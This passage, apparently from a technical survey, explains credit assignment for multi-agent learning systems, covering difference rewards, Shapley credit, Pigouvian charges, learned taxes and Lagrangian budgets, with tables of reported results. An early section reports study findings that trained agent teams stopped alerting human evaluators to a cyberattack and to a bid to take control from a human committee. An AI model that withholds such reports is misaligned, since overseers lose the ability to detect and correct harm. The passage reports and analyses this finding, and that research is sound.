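The organisation beat the ordinary single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. Most of this gain came from doing more work. On the benchmarks the organisation won where the researchers also tested a single agent with equal output, that agent recovered about four fifths of the gain. Across 14 benchmarks, the organisation scored less than a percentage point higher on average than the eight separate agents. Its clearer advantage was speed. The researchers calculated that it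 took about a third as long as the single agent with equal output and a little over half as long as the separate agents.

All these tests compare ways of running one model after training, so they can't show whether a shared reward trains a better model than separate rewards would. Zarov and colleagues didn't train a comparison model with separate rewards for each agent, and they lacked the computing power to train a single-agent model on the same tasks. The model also got less training in single-agent mode, since about 90% of the training text came from teams. The project does show that a shared reward, with a deadline and a few extra penalties, can train a useful team of up to nine agents.

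It is less clear that a shared reward would work with hundreds of policies. By the 8N rule, nine policies need 72 trials where one would need 8, which is manageable. Sharing weights may reduce the number further. If the 100 policies in the earlier example were copies facing the same choice, the learner could pool their 100 estimates, and 8 trials of each action would again be enough. Avalon's specialists have different jobs, so pooling can help only with the lessons they have in common. Zarov and colleagues needed large batches even for nine agents, and they say it is unclear how far the method alone will scale.

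They also tested how the organisation treated people outside it. In simulated scenarios, the agents almost never took part in harmful acts, but they became less likely to report them during training. When other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack, an agent alerted the human evaluators in 77% of runs early in training and in none by the end. Reports also nearly disappeared in a scenario about taking control from a human committee. In a third scenario, about a doctored safety report, reports fell and then largely recovered.

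Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents stopped reporting because nothing in training rewarded them for telling outsiders. They didn't test this explanation, and other researchers have found that single agents also report wrongdoing less often when tasks are more complex.

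## Rewarding each policy for its own contribution to the whole

The difference reward keeps the same goal as a shared reward but removes much of the noise that the other policies add. It is G minus what G would have been without the policy:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

Here z is what every policy did, and z₋ᵢ is the same situation with policy i absent or taking a fixed default action.

Suppose policy i changes its action, so that z becomes z′, while the other policies carry on as before. Taking i out of z′ leaves the same situation as taking i out of z, so the subtracted term doesn't change. It follows that

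Dᵢ(z′) − Dᵢ(z) = G(z′) − G(z)

Any change by i that raises Dᵢ therefore raises G by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer call a reward "factored" if it rises exactly when G does. They prove that the reward is still factored if designers subtract from G anything that policy i cannot affect.

In the earlier example with policy A and the database, G is 0 when A is off, so A's difference reward is 6x − x² and A chooses a load of 3. The subtraction matters more when there are many policies. If G is the sum of 100 separate contributions, the other 99 appear in both terms and cancel. This cuts the 800 trials per action in the earlier calculation to 8.

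Some noise remains if the contributions interact. In an example from Wolpert and Tumer, two policies choose numbers x and y, and G = xy. Removing the first policy by setting x to 0 gives a difference reward of xy, which still varies with y. A reward that depended only on x would not have this noise, but it would push x in the wrong direction either when y is positive or when y is negative.

### Ten drivers and two roads

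Suppose ten drivers each choose between two roads. The first takes n minutes when n drivers use it, and the second always takes 10 minutes. The total travel time is n² + 10(10 − n), and G is minus that total.

If each driver cares only about their own delay, all ten can end up on the first road. Each driver then takes 10 minutes, for a total of 100 minutes, and nobody would save time by switching. Nine drivers on the first road and one on the second is also stable, with a total of 91 minutes.

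A difference reward penalizes each driver for the minutes they add to the total. If one of the n drivers on the first road stayed at home, the total would fall by n² − (n − 1)² = 2n − 1 minutes, which is the driver's own n minutes plus one minute for each of the other n − 1 drivers. A driver on the second road adds 10 minutes to the total.

| Drivers on first road | Delay of each | Cost each bears under difference rewards | Total for all ten |
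|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 76 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 75 |
| 6 | 6 | 11 | 76 |
| 9 | 9 | 17 | 91 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 100 |

The fifth driver on the first road is penalized 9 minutes, which is better than the 10 for the second road. A sixth would be penalized 11 and so takes the second road. Five drivers use each road, and the total is 75 minutes, the lowest possible. A toll on the first road worth n − 1 minutes would produce the same split among drivers with goals of their own.

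### The bar experiment

Wolpert and Tumer tested difference rewards on a version of the El Farol bar problem, the economist Brian Arthur's puzzle about when to visit a bar that may be crowded. Every week, each of 168 agents chose one of seven nights to attend. A night with y people added y·e^(−y/6) to G, an amount that is highest when six people attend. Each agent kept an estimate of its reward for each night and increasingly favoured the nights with the highest estimates.

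The researchers compared three rewards. One divided each night's value equally among the agents who came. Another gave every agent G. The third, the difference reward, gave each agent G minus what G would have been if that agent had stayed at home.

Equal shares can reward a person for lowering the total. Under the formula, a night with six people is worth 2.21, and a seventh person lowers that to 2.18. The seventh person still receives an equal share of 0.31, but their difference reward is −0.03.

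With so many agents, at least one night has to be overcrowded. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the remaining night. The formula gives this arrangement a value of about 13.2, compared with 3.1 if the agents spread out evenly.

Wolpert and Tumer averaged 50 runs for each reward. The shared reward and the difference reward both eventually reached the best result, but the shared reward took much longer. When only one night counted towards G, it took 1,250 weeks, about five times as long as the difference reward. When all seven nights counted equally, it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. Under the equal-shares reward, results were poor and got worse as the agents learned.

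The difference reward also required less information than the shared reward, because an agent could calculate it from the attendance on its own night instead of on all seven.

In simulations of packet routing, Wolpert and Tumer compared routers trained on difference rewards with routers that were always given the shortest path for their own packets. The trained routers had worse information but achieved higher total throughput, because the shortest-path routers didn't account for the bottlenecks they caused.

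However, a high G can be very bad for some parties. In the bar example, the arrangement with the highest G leaves 132 people in a room that suits six. Wolpert and Tumer acknowledge that a policy with a factored reward can do any amount of harm to another policy's metric, as long as G rises. Difference rewards therefore discourage displaced costs only when those costs exceed the gains elsewhere.

### When other policies react

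The proof that Dᵢ rises with G assumes that the other policies don't change their behavior. If they react to policy i, a carelessly calculated difference reward can rise when G falls.

Wolpert and Tumer showed this with leaders and followers. Each leader chose a night, and its two followers had to attend that night too. Suppose there are only two nights, and a leader and its followers together add 0 to G if they go on night 0 and 1 if they go on night 1, so the leader should choose night 1.

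Suppose engineers calculate the leader's difference reward by moving only the leader to night 0 and leaving the followers on night 1. This can never happen, but the formula for G may still give it a value, say 2. The leader then receives 1 − 2 = −1 for choosing night 1 and 0 for choosing night 0, so it learns to choose night 0. Moving the followers as well gives the correct reward for night 1, which is 1 − 0 = 1.

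The calculation therefore has to reset everything that the policy affects, which Wolpert and Tumer call its effect set. In their worst-case tests, wrong effect sets led to poor results that got worse over time. At week 500, a program found the two agents whose attendance correlated most closely with each agent's and added them to that agent's effect set. Performance quickly rose to the best possible level. The case was easy because every leader had exactly two followers who always copied it.

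Wolpert and Tumer see an advantage in using an imaginary situation that need not be physically possible, because engineers then don't have to predict how the system would have developed without the policy. The engineers need only a record of what happened and a formula for G.

### Choosing the default action

Designers also have to decide what "without the policy" means. In the bar experiment, it meant staying at home, but the equivalent for a car already in traffic is less obvious.

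Any fixed default keeps the reward factored. In the road example, suppose the default is to take the second road instead of staying at home. A driver on the first road then receives 10 − (2n − 1) = 11 − 2n, and a driver on the second receives 0. The sixth driver still prefers the second road, because the reward for taking the first would be 11 − 12 = −1. However, the default can affect how noisy the reward is. Wolpert and Tumer used zero for simplicity, although they say designers should ideally choose the default that makes learning easiest.

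The aristocrat utility avoids choosing a single default by subtracting the average of G over all the actions policy i might have taken, weighted by how likely the policy was to take each one (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020, *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*). Suppose four drivers are on the first road, and a fifth takes it half the time. If the fifth driver takes the first road, that adds 9 minutes to the total, and taking the second adds 10, so the average is 9.5. The fifth driver's reward is +0.5 for the first road and −0.5 for the second. A positive reward therefore means the action was better for the system than the policy's average choice.

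### Estimating what would have happened

Engineers can calculate these rewards exactly if they know the formula for G or have a simulator they can reset and rerun. Otherwise, they see only the value of G for what actually happened and have to estimate the rest.

One option is to train a neural network to predict the reward from the situation and every agent's action. Engineers can then change one agent's action in the input while keeping the others the same. The number of predictions needed for an agent grows with the number of actions open to that agent, not with the number of combinations of actions across the team. The network is needed only during training.

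Another option is COMA, short for Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients. It uses a central critic, a network that estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward when the agents take joint action a in situation s. Agent i's learning signal is

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(b) Q(s, b, a₋ᵢ)

where the sum runs over every action b that agent i could have taken, πᵢ(b) is the probability that it would have taken b, and a₋ᵢ is what the others did. This is the aristocrat utility with predicted future reward in place of the immediate reward.

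Castellini and colleagues argue that a critic is harder to train than a reward model. A critic learns partly from its own predictions, and the values it should predict keep changing as the policies change, whereas a reward model learns from rewards the system actually produced.

They tested the methods on two tasks in a 10 × 10 grid, with 10 runs per setting. In one, agents spread out to cover a set of landmarks, and in the other, they tried to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. On the landmark task, exact difference rewards worked well for every team size. The learned reward model matched them with three agents and fell behind with larger teams, but it still beat COMA. On the pursuit task, the reward model nearly matched the exact rewards. With five or eight agents, COMA did worse than agents that simply learned from the shared reward. The researchers tuned the learning rates with three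 agents and reused them for larger teams, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage.

Castellini and colleagues also prove that subtracting the average doesn't change the direction of learning on average. An agent's action probabilities must sum to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. A term that is the same for every action therefore favours none of them. This is true even if the reward model is inaccurate, so its errors add noise but no systematic bias.

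However, this reasoning is sound only for one decision at a time. The proof extends it to whole episodes by assuming the agent's current action doesn't affect the terms subtracted later, but current actions often affect what happens later. Suppose an agent opens a door, and the team then earns 10 at every step whatever the agent does next. All the agent's later difference rewards are 0, so it gets no credit for opening the door. COMA's critic can give it that credit because Q includes future rewards.

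### Shapley values

Removing one agent at a time gives odd results when two agents do the same work. If both find the answer, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a difference reward of 0. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, instead averages how much an agent adds over every order in which the agents could join. Whichever of the two joins first adds everything and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit. For n agents, the formula is

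φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S of the other agents, |S| is the number of agents in the group, and v(S) is what the group achieves by itself.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes using Shapley values to train teams of language models. The credits given to the agents add up to the team's total score. Agents that contribute equally get equal credit, an agent that makes no difference gets none, and a harmful agent can get negative credit. Difference rewards don't add up to the total. With five drivers on each road, they assign the drivers 5 × 9 + 5 × 10 = 95 minutes, although the real total is 75.

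But dividing the total exactly can give the wrong incentive. If five drivers join the first road one at a time, they add 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 minutes. Shapley credit averages each driver's addition over every possible order, so each driver's share is 5 minutes, which equals their own delay. This brings back the original problem, and all ten drivers can end up on the first road. Shapley credit is a reasonable way to divide credit after the fact, but a policy can raise its own Shapley credit while lowering G.

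Yang and colleagues argue that Shapley credit discourages competition, partly because an agent earns almost nothing by duplicating another's work. But their formula gives two agents half the credit each if either could produce the full answer alone.

Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because ten agents can form 1,024 different groups. Yang and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, simulating a group by replaying the original conversation until a missing agent's first turn. The remaining agents then write new messages, while the missing agent does nothing or a fixed reference model takes its place.

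### Tests on language-model systems

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, studied systems that combine several components, such as language models and search tools. They trained a local reward function for each component that they wanted to tune:

1. They ran the system as far as the component and sampled two possible outputs.
2. They ran the rest of the system from each output and measured the average final score.
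3. They trained the local reward function to give a higher value to the output that led to the better score.
4. They tuned the component to raise its local reward, and kept the change only if the whole system improved on a small validation set.
5. They updated the local reward functions with a small batch of new data, because a change to one component affects which outputs are useful from the others.

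Optimas doesn't subtract a counterfactual, and doesn't need to, because both outputs start from the same point and subtracting the same number from both wouldn't change their ranking. The table compares Optimas with the untuned systems and with the best other tuning method for each task. The last column shows how often the local reward function gave a higher reward to the output with the higher expected system score.

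| Task | Untuned | Best other method | Optimas | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation (accuracy) | 21.21 | 21.89 | 24.24 | 84.93% |
| Medical questions (accuracy) | 57.46 | 67.93 | 69.13 | 65.28% |
| Biomedical search (mean reciprocal rank) | 40.73 | 41.40 | 50.54 | 76.64% |
| Multi-step questions (F1) | 33.80 | 44.90 | 50.48 | 72.40% |
| Code generation (pass rate) | 36.67 | 35.71 | 38.92 | 90.57% |

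Wu and colleagues report that Optimas achieved an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best baseline. The gain is about 10.6% when Optimas is compared with the higher of the two alternatives in each row. Optimas was the only method that improved all five systems, and it used about as many system runs as its two main rivals.

These results don't show how much of the gain came from the local rewards, because Optimas could tune prompts, model weights and other settings, while each competing method could tune only some of these. Wu and colleagues compared Optimas directly with training on the system's reward only once, on product recommendation. Training on the system's reward scored 21.89, with a reported spread of ±2.65, which is larger than its gap to Optimas. In a more controlled test, they tuned a single component with local reward functions of varying accuracy, and the more accurate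 functions generally led to better system scores.

A local reward function also inherits the faults of the system's metric. On the multi-step questions, it learned to score short answers higher because the F1 metric favours them.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for training teams in which a planner assigns subtasks to workers. All the agents use the same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, with different instructions. Each agent's reward has three parts: whether the team's final answer was right, a credit for the agent's contribution, and a score for using tools correctly. The planner's credit is based on the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero.

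SHARP's name refers to Shapley values, but it credits each worker with a difference reward, which is the original result minus the result with only that worker removed. The method leaves the other agents' work in place, including anything that drew on the removed worker's findings. A useful worker could therefore get no credit because another agent had repeated its findings, which is the same problem as with the leaders and followers.

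SHARP averaged 32.56 across four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, the strongest competing method, which gives all agents the same reward. Its lead was 3.76 points on MuSiQue but only 0.19 on FRAMES. The share of workers that made the result worse fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. SHARP also added the tool-use score, so the overall comparison doesn't isolate how much of its lead came from the individual credits.

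Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, using a system that writes reports on chest X-rays. Three agents describe the left, right and central parts of the image, and a fourth combines their notes into a report. The researchers trained all four together, starting from the same 4-billion-parameter medical model but adjusting a separate copy of its parameters for each agent. The shared reward combined two measures of clinical accuracy with one of similarity to a reference report.

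In the counterfactual version, Baba and colleagues removed one regional agent's notes, had the fourth agent write the report again, and rewarded the regional agent with the difference between the two reports' scores. The fourth agent kept the shared reward. They also trained a single agent for comparison. RadGraph checks findings and how they relate, CheXbert checks for 14 common findings, and GREEN uses a language model to grade clinical correctness.

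| Dataset and measure | Shared reward | Counterfactual reward | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, RadGraph F1 | 0.316 | 0.292 | 0.299 |
| MIMIC-CXR, CheXbert F1 | 0.556 | 0.518 | 0.502 |
| MIMIC-CXR, GREEN | 0.398 | 0.369 | 0.377 |
| IU X-ray, RadGraph F1 | 0.365 | 0.349 | 0.358 |
| IU X-ray, CheXbert F1 | 0.516 | 0.478 | 0.495 |
| IU X-ray, GREEN | 0.659 | 0.614 | 0.629 |

The shared reward did slightly better on all six measures, and the counterfactual version beat the single agent on only one. Baba and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, so some of the gaps could be due to chance.

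Their explanation is that the fourth agent never has to work without the notes in normal use. The difference in reward therefore depends both on how useful the notes were and on how well the agent copes with an unfamiliar input.

The subtraction may also have added noise. When two scores have equal variance, their difference has lower variance than either score only if their correlation is above one half. Each rewritten report adds its own random variation, which lowers the correlation. The training method already compared several attempts at the same X-ray, which removed variation caused by some images being harder than others. With only four agents, there may have been little noise left for the counterfactual reward to remove. Baba and colleagues didn't test this.

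### When the extra machinery pays

Difference rewards are most useful when there are many policies and calculating what would have happened without each one takes little computation. If every counterfactual requires a full run of the system, most of the saving in runs disappears. With 100 policies, each trial needs one ordinary run and 100 more, each with a different policy removed. Eight trials of an action then take 808 runs, compared with 800 under the plain shared reward. In the bar experiment, each agent needed only a short calculation from the attendance on one night.

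A learned reward model can estimate counterfactuals with little computation, but it must be accurate about actions the agents rarely take. Castellini and colleagues found that, on the landmark task, their model's errors on these actions grew with team size and its performance also fell behind.

Difference rewards don't help policies escape a bad equilibrium. If the vans and the warehouse have both settled on mornings, switching only the vans to nights lowers the vans' difference reward by as much as it lowers G. Difference rewards also omit effects on anyone left out of G.

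For a few agents working on a short task, a shared reward is the better starting point, as Baba and colleagues conclude for their radiology system. Difference rewards are worth trying when training with the shared reward is too slow and engineers can estimate each policy's effect without rerunning the whole system.

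## Charging a policy for the costs it causes

A charge requires less information than a difference reward, which needs an estimate of how the whole system would have done without the policy. The policy keeps its own metric, and engineers subtract a set amount for each unit of a harmful activity, like a tax. In the example of policy A and the database, they need to know how much a unit of load harms B, but not how much A gains from it.

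With a charge of c per unit, A's reward becomes 10x − x² − cx, which peaks at x = (10 − c)/2. Each unit costs B 4, and charging A that amount leads it to choose a load of 3, the best load for the system.

| Charge per unit | Load A chooses | A's own metric | Cost to B | System objective G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 18.75 | 10 | 8.75 |
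| 8 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 |

An inexact charge can still help, which matters because displaced costs are hard to measure. Here an error of e in the charge lowers G by e²/4, so a charge half the right size still recovers three quarters of the waste. Any charge between 0 and 8 is better than none.

When the loss per unit changes with the load, the charge has to match B's marginal loss, which is the loss per unit from a little more load. Suppose B loses x² instead of 4x. G is then 10x − 2x², which peaks at x = 2.5. At that load, B loses an average of 2.5 per unit, but its marginal loss is 5. A charge of 5 leads A to x = 2.5, where the system nets 12.5. A charge equal to the average loss of 2.5 leads A to x = 3.75, where the system nets only about 9.4.

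Charges also tend to reduce the useful activity that causes the harm. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested language-model agents and found that a penalty for harming absent teams cut the harmful share of the agents' assistance from 43.9% to 24.1%, but also made them help less often.

### Pigou's tax and Coase's reply

Economists call this kind of charge a Pigouvian tax, because it closes the gap that Pigou described between private and social net product. *The Coase Theorem and the Theory of the State* describes the usual version, in which the government taxes a factory's smoky output at its marginal cost to others. The owner still pursues profit, but the tax on the smoke now reduces that profit.

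Coase (1960) challenged this tradition in *The Problem of Social Cost*. Pigou had implicitly assumed that the harmed party had a right to be free of the harm (Essential Scholars, 2023). Coase instead saw two parties that want to use the same resource in conflicting ways. Smoke harms the neighbours, but a ban on smoke harms the factory, and it may be unclear who holds the right.

If the rights are clear, the parties can bargain. Suppose A has the right to send as many queries as it likes. Cutting the load from 5 to 3 would cost A 4 and save B 8, so B could pay A anything between 4 and 8 and both would gain. Suppose instead that B has the right to refuse all queries. A load of 3 is worth 21 to A and costs B 12, so A could pay B anything between 12 and 21 for permission to send that load. In both cases, a load of 3 gives the parties the largest total gain.

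According to the Coase theorem, if bargaining costs nothing and the rights are well defined, the parties use resources in the same way whoever holds the rights. The Dallas Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, illustrates this with a railroad that damages a farmer's land. If the two can bargain at no cost, the farmer plants one field, the railroad runs one train a day and the total gain is $190 whoever holds the rights, though the division of the gain changes.

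Bargaining takes time, information and a way to enforce the deal. Two firms may manage it, but thousands of commuters who each lose a few minutes behind a delivery van probably won't.

Coase also asked which remedy would be cheapest, and sometimes the harmed party can provide it. Suppose B's engineers can add a cache that costs 3 and cuts B's loss from 4 per unit to 2. With no charge on A, the load stays at 5, B loses 10 plus the 3 for the cache, and the system nets 12, compared with 9 if the engineers charge A and leave the database alone. If they do both, the right charge is 2, A chooses a load of 4, and the system nets 13.

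A tax alone doesn't compensate B. At a charge of 4, A pays 12 and B still loses 12. In the Dallas Fed's account of Pigou's tax, the railroad pays the government an amount equal to the damage the farmer suffers. In a learning system, the charge is only subtracted from a reward, so nobody receives it. Compensating B would be fairer, but it could weaken B's reason to adapt. If B were fully compensated for every loss from A's queries, adding the cache would cost B 3 and gain it nothing.

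In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) treat correcting harm and redistributing costs and gains as separate purposes of a tax. One of their examples is data centres that raise electricity bills for nearby residents. A tax on electricity use would encourage companies to use less, while a tax on reserved capacity would encourage steadier demand. Either tax could also raise money to lower the residents' bills, but the government would have to decide to spend it that way. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes.

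### A planner that learns the tax

Often nobody knows the right charge in advance. In *LOPT*, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find it in sequential social dilemmas, which are multi-step games where individual gain harms the group.

In one of these games, Cleanup, agents earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Waste builds up in a river and slows the growth of apples, but cleaning it earns nothing, so each agent does best if others clean. In the other, Escape Room, an agent earns 10 points for leaving through a door that opens only while enough others pull a lever. An agent loses a point for moving to the lever, or for moving to the door when too few others are pulling the lever.

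LOPT (Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax) adds a central tax planner that observes the whole game and every agent's action. Training works as follows:

1. For each agent i, the planner chooses a tax rate θᵢ and a share δᵢ of the revenue to pay back as an allowance.
2. If the agent's original reward is rᵢ, it now receives rᵢ − θᵢrᵢ + δᵢ Σⱼ θⱼrⱼ.
3. Each agent's learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise this new reward.
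4. The planner's learning algorithm makes a set of rates more likely if it expects them to lead to a high total of the agents' original rewards. It also penalizes any gap between the taxes collected and the allowances paid.

For example, if a harvester earns 10 and a cleaner earns 0, taxing the harvester 40% and giving the revenue to the cleaner would leave them with 6 and 4.

LOPT taxes rewards rather than taxing harmful acts directly, so the rate has to change with behaviour. A flat 50% tax on policy A would halve its reward at every load, so its reward would still peak at a load of 5. To match a charge of 4 per unit, the rate would have to be 57% at a load of 3 and 80% at a load of 5. LOPT's planner can vary the rate this way because it sees the agents' actions when it sets the rates.

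Hua and colleagues measure an agent's externality as the welfare lost when that agent departs from the best joint action while everyone else sticks to it. They argue that a planner maximizing total welfare will learn a tax "qualitatively equivalent" to this loss. Their proof leaves out the agents' influence on each other, and it shows only that the tax is large enough to deter the harmful action. A tax far above the loss could also deter it, so the learned tax rates aren't reliable measurements of displaced costs.

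In Escape Room, the best possible total is 9 with two agents, when one pulls the lever and the other leaves, and 8 with three agents, when two pull the lever and one leaves. LOPT quickly reached both totals by taxing the agent that left and paying those that pulled the lever. Agents that learned only from their own rewards never cooperated. In Cleanup, LOPT came close to the best total with two agents. In an example with five agents, one became a full-time cleaner, two became full-time harvesters and two did both jobs. The harvesters paid heavy taxes, and the full-time cleaner received large allowances.

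These results show that a learned tax can produce a useful division of labour in small games. They don't show that it works better than a shared reward, because Hua and colleagues didn't compare it with agents trained on the group's total reward. The planner learns from that total, so somebody still has to define and measure G. The planner also needs to observe the entire system. Hua and colleagues list a decentralized version that needs less computation as future work.

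### Agents that learn to pay each other

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method closer to Coase's bargaining, called LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), which has no central planner. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, which sets how much reward the agent gives each of the others based on what they do. These rewards can't be negative, so an agent can reward another for stopping a harmful activity but can't penalize it for continuing.

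An ordinary learning algorithm has trouble discovering useful payments. A payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later, while the algorithm credits an action only with what happens in the same episode. LIO therefore takes the recipient's learning into account:

1. The agents play an episode. Each receives its own reward from the game plus any payments from the others.
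2. Each agent updates its policy to raise that total.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each agent updates its incentive function to raise its own game reward in the second episode, minus a cost for the payments it made in the first.

For the last step, the algorithm needs to know how agent i's payments affected i's own game reward. It multiplies two effects for each recipient j and adds up the results:

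∇Jᵢ = Σⱼ (effect of i's payments on j's policy) × (effect of j's policy on i's game reward)

Agent i can calculate the first effect if it knows how the others learn. Yang and colleagues also tested a version in which each agent estimates the others' policies by watching them. This version also solved Escape Room, but learned more slowly.

LIO agents came close to the best totals in Escape Room with two and three agents, over 20 runs. Ordinary learning agents that were given an action for rewarding others sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. In Cleanup, with two agents and five runs, one LIO agent cleaned while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total approached that of a pair trained centrally on the joint reward, which Yang and colleagues used as an approximate upper limit.

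The harvester didn't always reward the right actions. Late in training, it began to reward a test agent for firing its cleaning beam and missing, although it had earlier given much larger rewards for successful cleaning. Yang and colleagues suggest that it forgot the difference because its real partner no longer missed. Hua and colleagues later found that LIO failed to learn efficient policies in Cleanup when the agents could also turn around, which the original tests hadn't allowed.

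Giving other agents incentives can also benefit the giver while leaving the group worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two LIO agents learned to cooperate, for a combined reward of about −2. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent gave its partner incentives to cooperate and then defected, and the combined reward fell to about −3. LIO agents also can't refuse an incentive, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop one agent from exploiting another this way.

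A payment in LIO also differs from a transfer of money. The recipient's policy learns from the payment as income, but the payer's policy doesn't learn from it as a loss, because only the incentive function is trained on the cost. If two companies' policies paid each other, the money would have to come out of somebody's account.

### A price on a shared budget

Engineers sometimes know how much total harm a system can bear but not what each unit of harm costs. They can then start with a price and adjust it until the total fits the budget. Mathematicians call this price a Lagrange multiplier, and usually write it as λ. If C is the measured total cost, d is the budget and β sets the size of each adjustment, the rule is

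λ ← max(0, λ + β(C − d))

The price rises while the cost exceeds the budget, falls when the cost is below it and never goes below zero.

Suppose the database's engineers want A's load to be at most 3, and set β to 1. At a price of 0, A chooses a load of 5, which is 2 over the budget, so the price rises to 2. A then chooses 4, and the price rises to 3. If A fully adapts each time, its load falls to 3.5, 3.25 and 3.125 as the price approaches 4. A price of 4 is the same charge as before, but the engineers found it without measuring B's loss per query.

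The price matches B's loss only because the engineers chose the right budget. With a budget of 4, the price would settle at 2 and the system would net 8. With a budget of 6, the price would stay at 0 and A would keep its load at 5, although B loses 20. The multiplier measures how much A would gain from a slightly larger budget, and somebody still has to judge how much harm to allow. Whether to limit harm directly or charge for it is a separate choice.

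### Dividing the price among agents

When several agents share a budget, engineers usually charge them all the same price. The standard economic argument for this is that each agent cuts back until a further cut would cost it more than the price, so most of the cuts fall on those who can make them cheaply.

*Who Bears the Burden* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which equal penalties may work badly. Two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor, and only one carries an urgent package. Equal penalties for a collision can leave both robots waiting, when it would be better for the one without the urgent package to give way.

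Their method, LiRA (Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation), learns how to divide the price. Agent i trains on the effective reward

rᵢ − N λ ρᵢ c

where rᵢ is its original reward, N is the number of agents, c is the shared cost and ρᵢ is agent i's share of responsibility. The shares add up to 1. If two agents have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, the first pays 1.5λ per unit of shared cost and the second pays 0.5λ. With several budgets, the agent pays a separate charge for each.

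The main theorem covers one type of Nash equilibrium among agents that must keep within the budget. Under certain conditions, each set of positive shares leads to exactly one equilibrium of this type. If the budget is binding, λ adjusts so that the total cost equals the budget for every set of shares. Welfare, the weighted sum of the agents' original rewards, can still differ from one set to another.

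In an example from the paper's appendix, two agents must cut their combined activity by 2, and an agent that cuts by u loses u²/2. If society counts the first agent's losses three times as heavily as the second's, equal cuts of 1 give a weighted loss of 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. Shares of 0.25 and 0.75 lead to cuts of 0.5 and 1.5, which lower the weighted loss to 1.5 with the same total activity.

If the agents' losses count equally in this example, equal shares are best, as the economists' argument suggests. Unequal shares can still help if the agents affect each other's rewards in ways the shared cost doesn't capture. They may also help agents that haven't finished learning, which is how LiRA uses them. It repeats the following cycle:

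1. It copies the agents and trains the copies briefly, several times over, with the current shares.
2. It measures the copies' welfare and estimates how a small change in the shares would affect it, including the effect on the data the copies collect.
3. It adjusts the shares, discards the copies and trains the real agents with the new shares.

Cao and colleagues tested LiRA on four simulated tasks. In CityLearn, buildings try to stay comfortable without overloading the electricity grid. In MABIM, agents manage stock for 400 products while limiting rejected orders. In Harvest, agents collect a common resource. In MetaDrive, agents drive cars under a limit on safety events. The researchers compared LiRA with equal shares and with a method that learns a separate multiplier for each agent. The table gives average welfare (higher is better), then LiRA's shared cost and the budget.

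| Task (agents) | Equal shares | Separate multipliers | LiRA | LiRA's cost | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityLearn (3), thousands | −16.87 | −16.87 | −14.51 | 28.73 kWh | 28.76 kWh |
| MABIM (400), millions | −596.31 | −597.27 | −591.36 | 21.30 million; 28.68 thousand | 20.35 million; 32.69 thousand |
| Harvest (7) | 42.73 | 44.73 | 50.27 | 36.82 | 68 |
| MetaDrive (4) | 49.72 | 60.94 | 64.26 | 0.890 events per 1,000 steps | 1.00 |

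LiRA had the highest average welfare on every task. Its largest gain was 29% over equal shares on MetaDrive, where it beat separate multipliers by only about 5%. It beat equal shares by about 18% on Harvest, 14% on CityLearn and 0.8% on MABIM, where it also exceeded one of the two budgets.

The evidence for these gains is weak, because Cao and colleagues trained each method only three times per task, or six times on MetaDrive. The MetaDrive results varied so much between runs that the 14.5-point gain over equal shares has a standard error of about 12, treating the runs as independent. The researchers matched the runs across methods, so the comparison may be somewhat more precise than this.

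It is also unclear how much of the gain came from dividing the price well. On Harvest, the shared cost was far below the budget under all three methods. The multiplier falls when the cost is below the budget, and once it reaches zero, the shares have no effect.

In the one CityLearn run examined in detail, two of the three buildings were too cold. LiRA gave them shares of 0.395 and 0.387, compared with 0.218 for the third building, which tended to be too warm. The cold buildings then used less cooling, which saved electricity and made them more comfortable. But a well-trained policy would have stopped overcooling without any charge, because overcooling lowers its own reward. These agents had trained on only 300 batches of 12 time steps, about as much data as five test episodes. The gain on this task therefore probably came more from correcting unfinished training than from dividing a sacrifice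 among the buildings.

The CityLearn result also depended heavily on LiRA's settings. Cao and colleagues tried six nearby settings with the same three random seeds, which fix the chance events in a run. Three gave lower welfare than equal shares, and all six exceeded the grid budget on average. The setting in the table was the best of the seven, so new seeds would probably show a smaller gain. One price for everyone is the simpler choice when policies have had time to learn, they affect each other only through the shared cost, and no agent's losses matter more than another's.

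## Limiting what a policy may do to others

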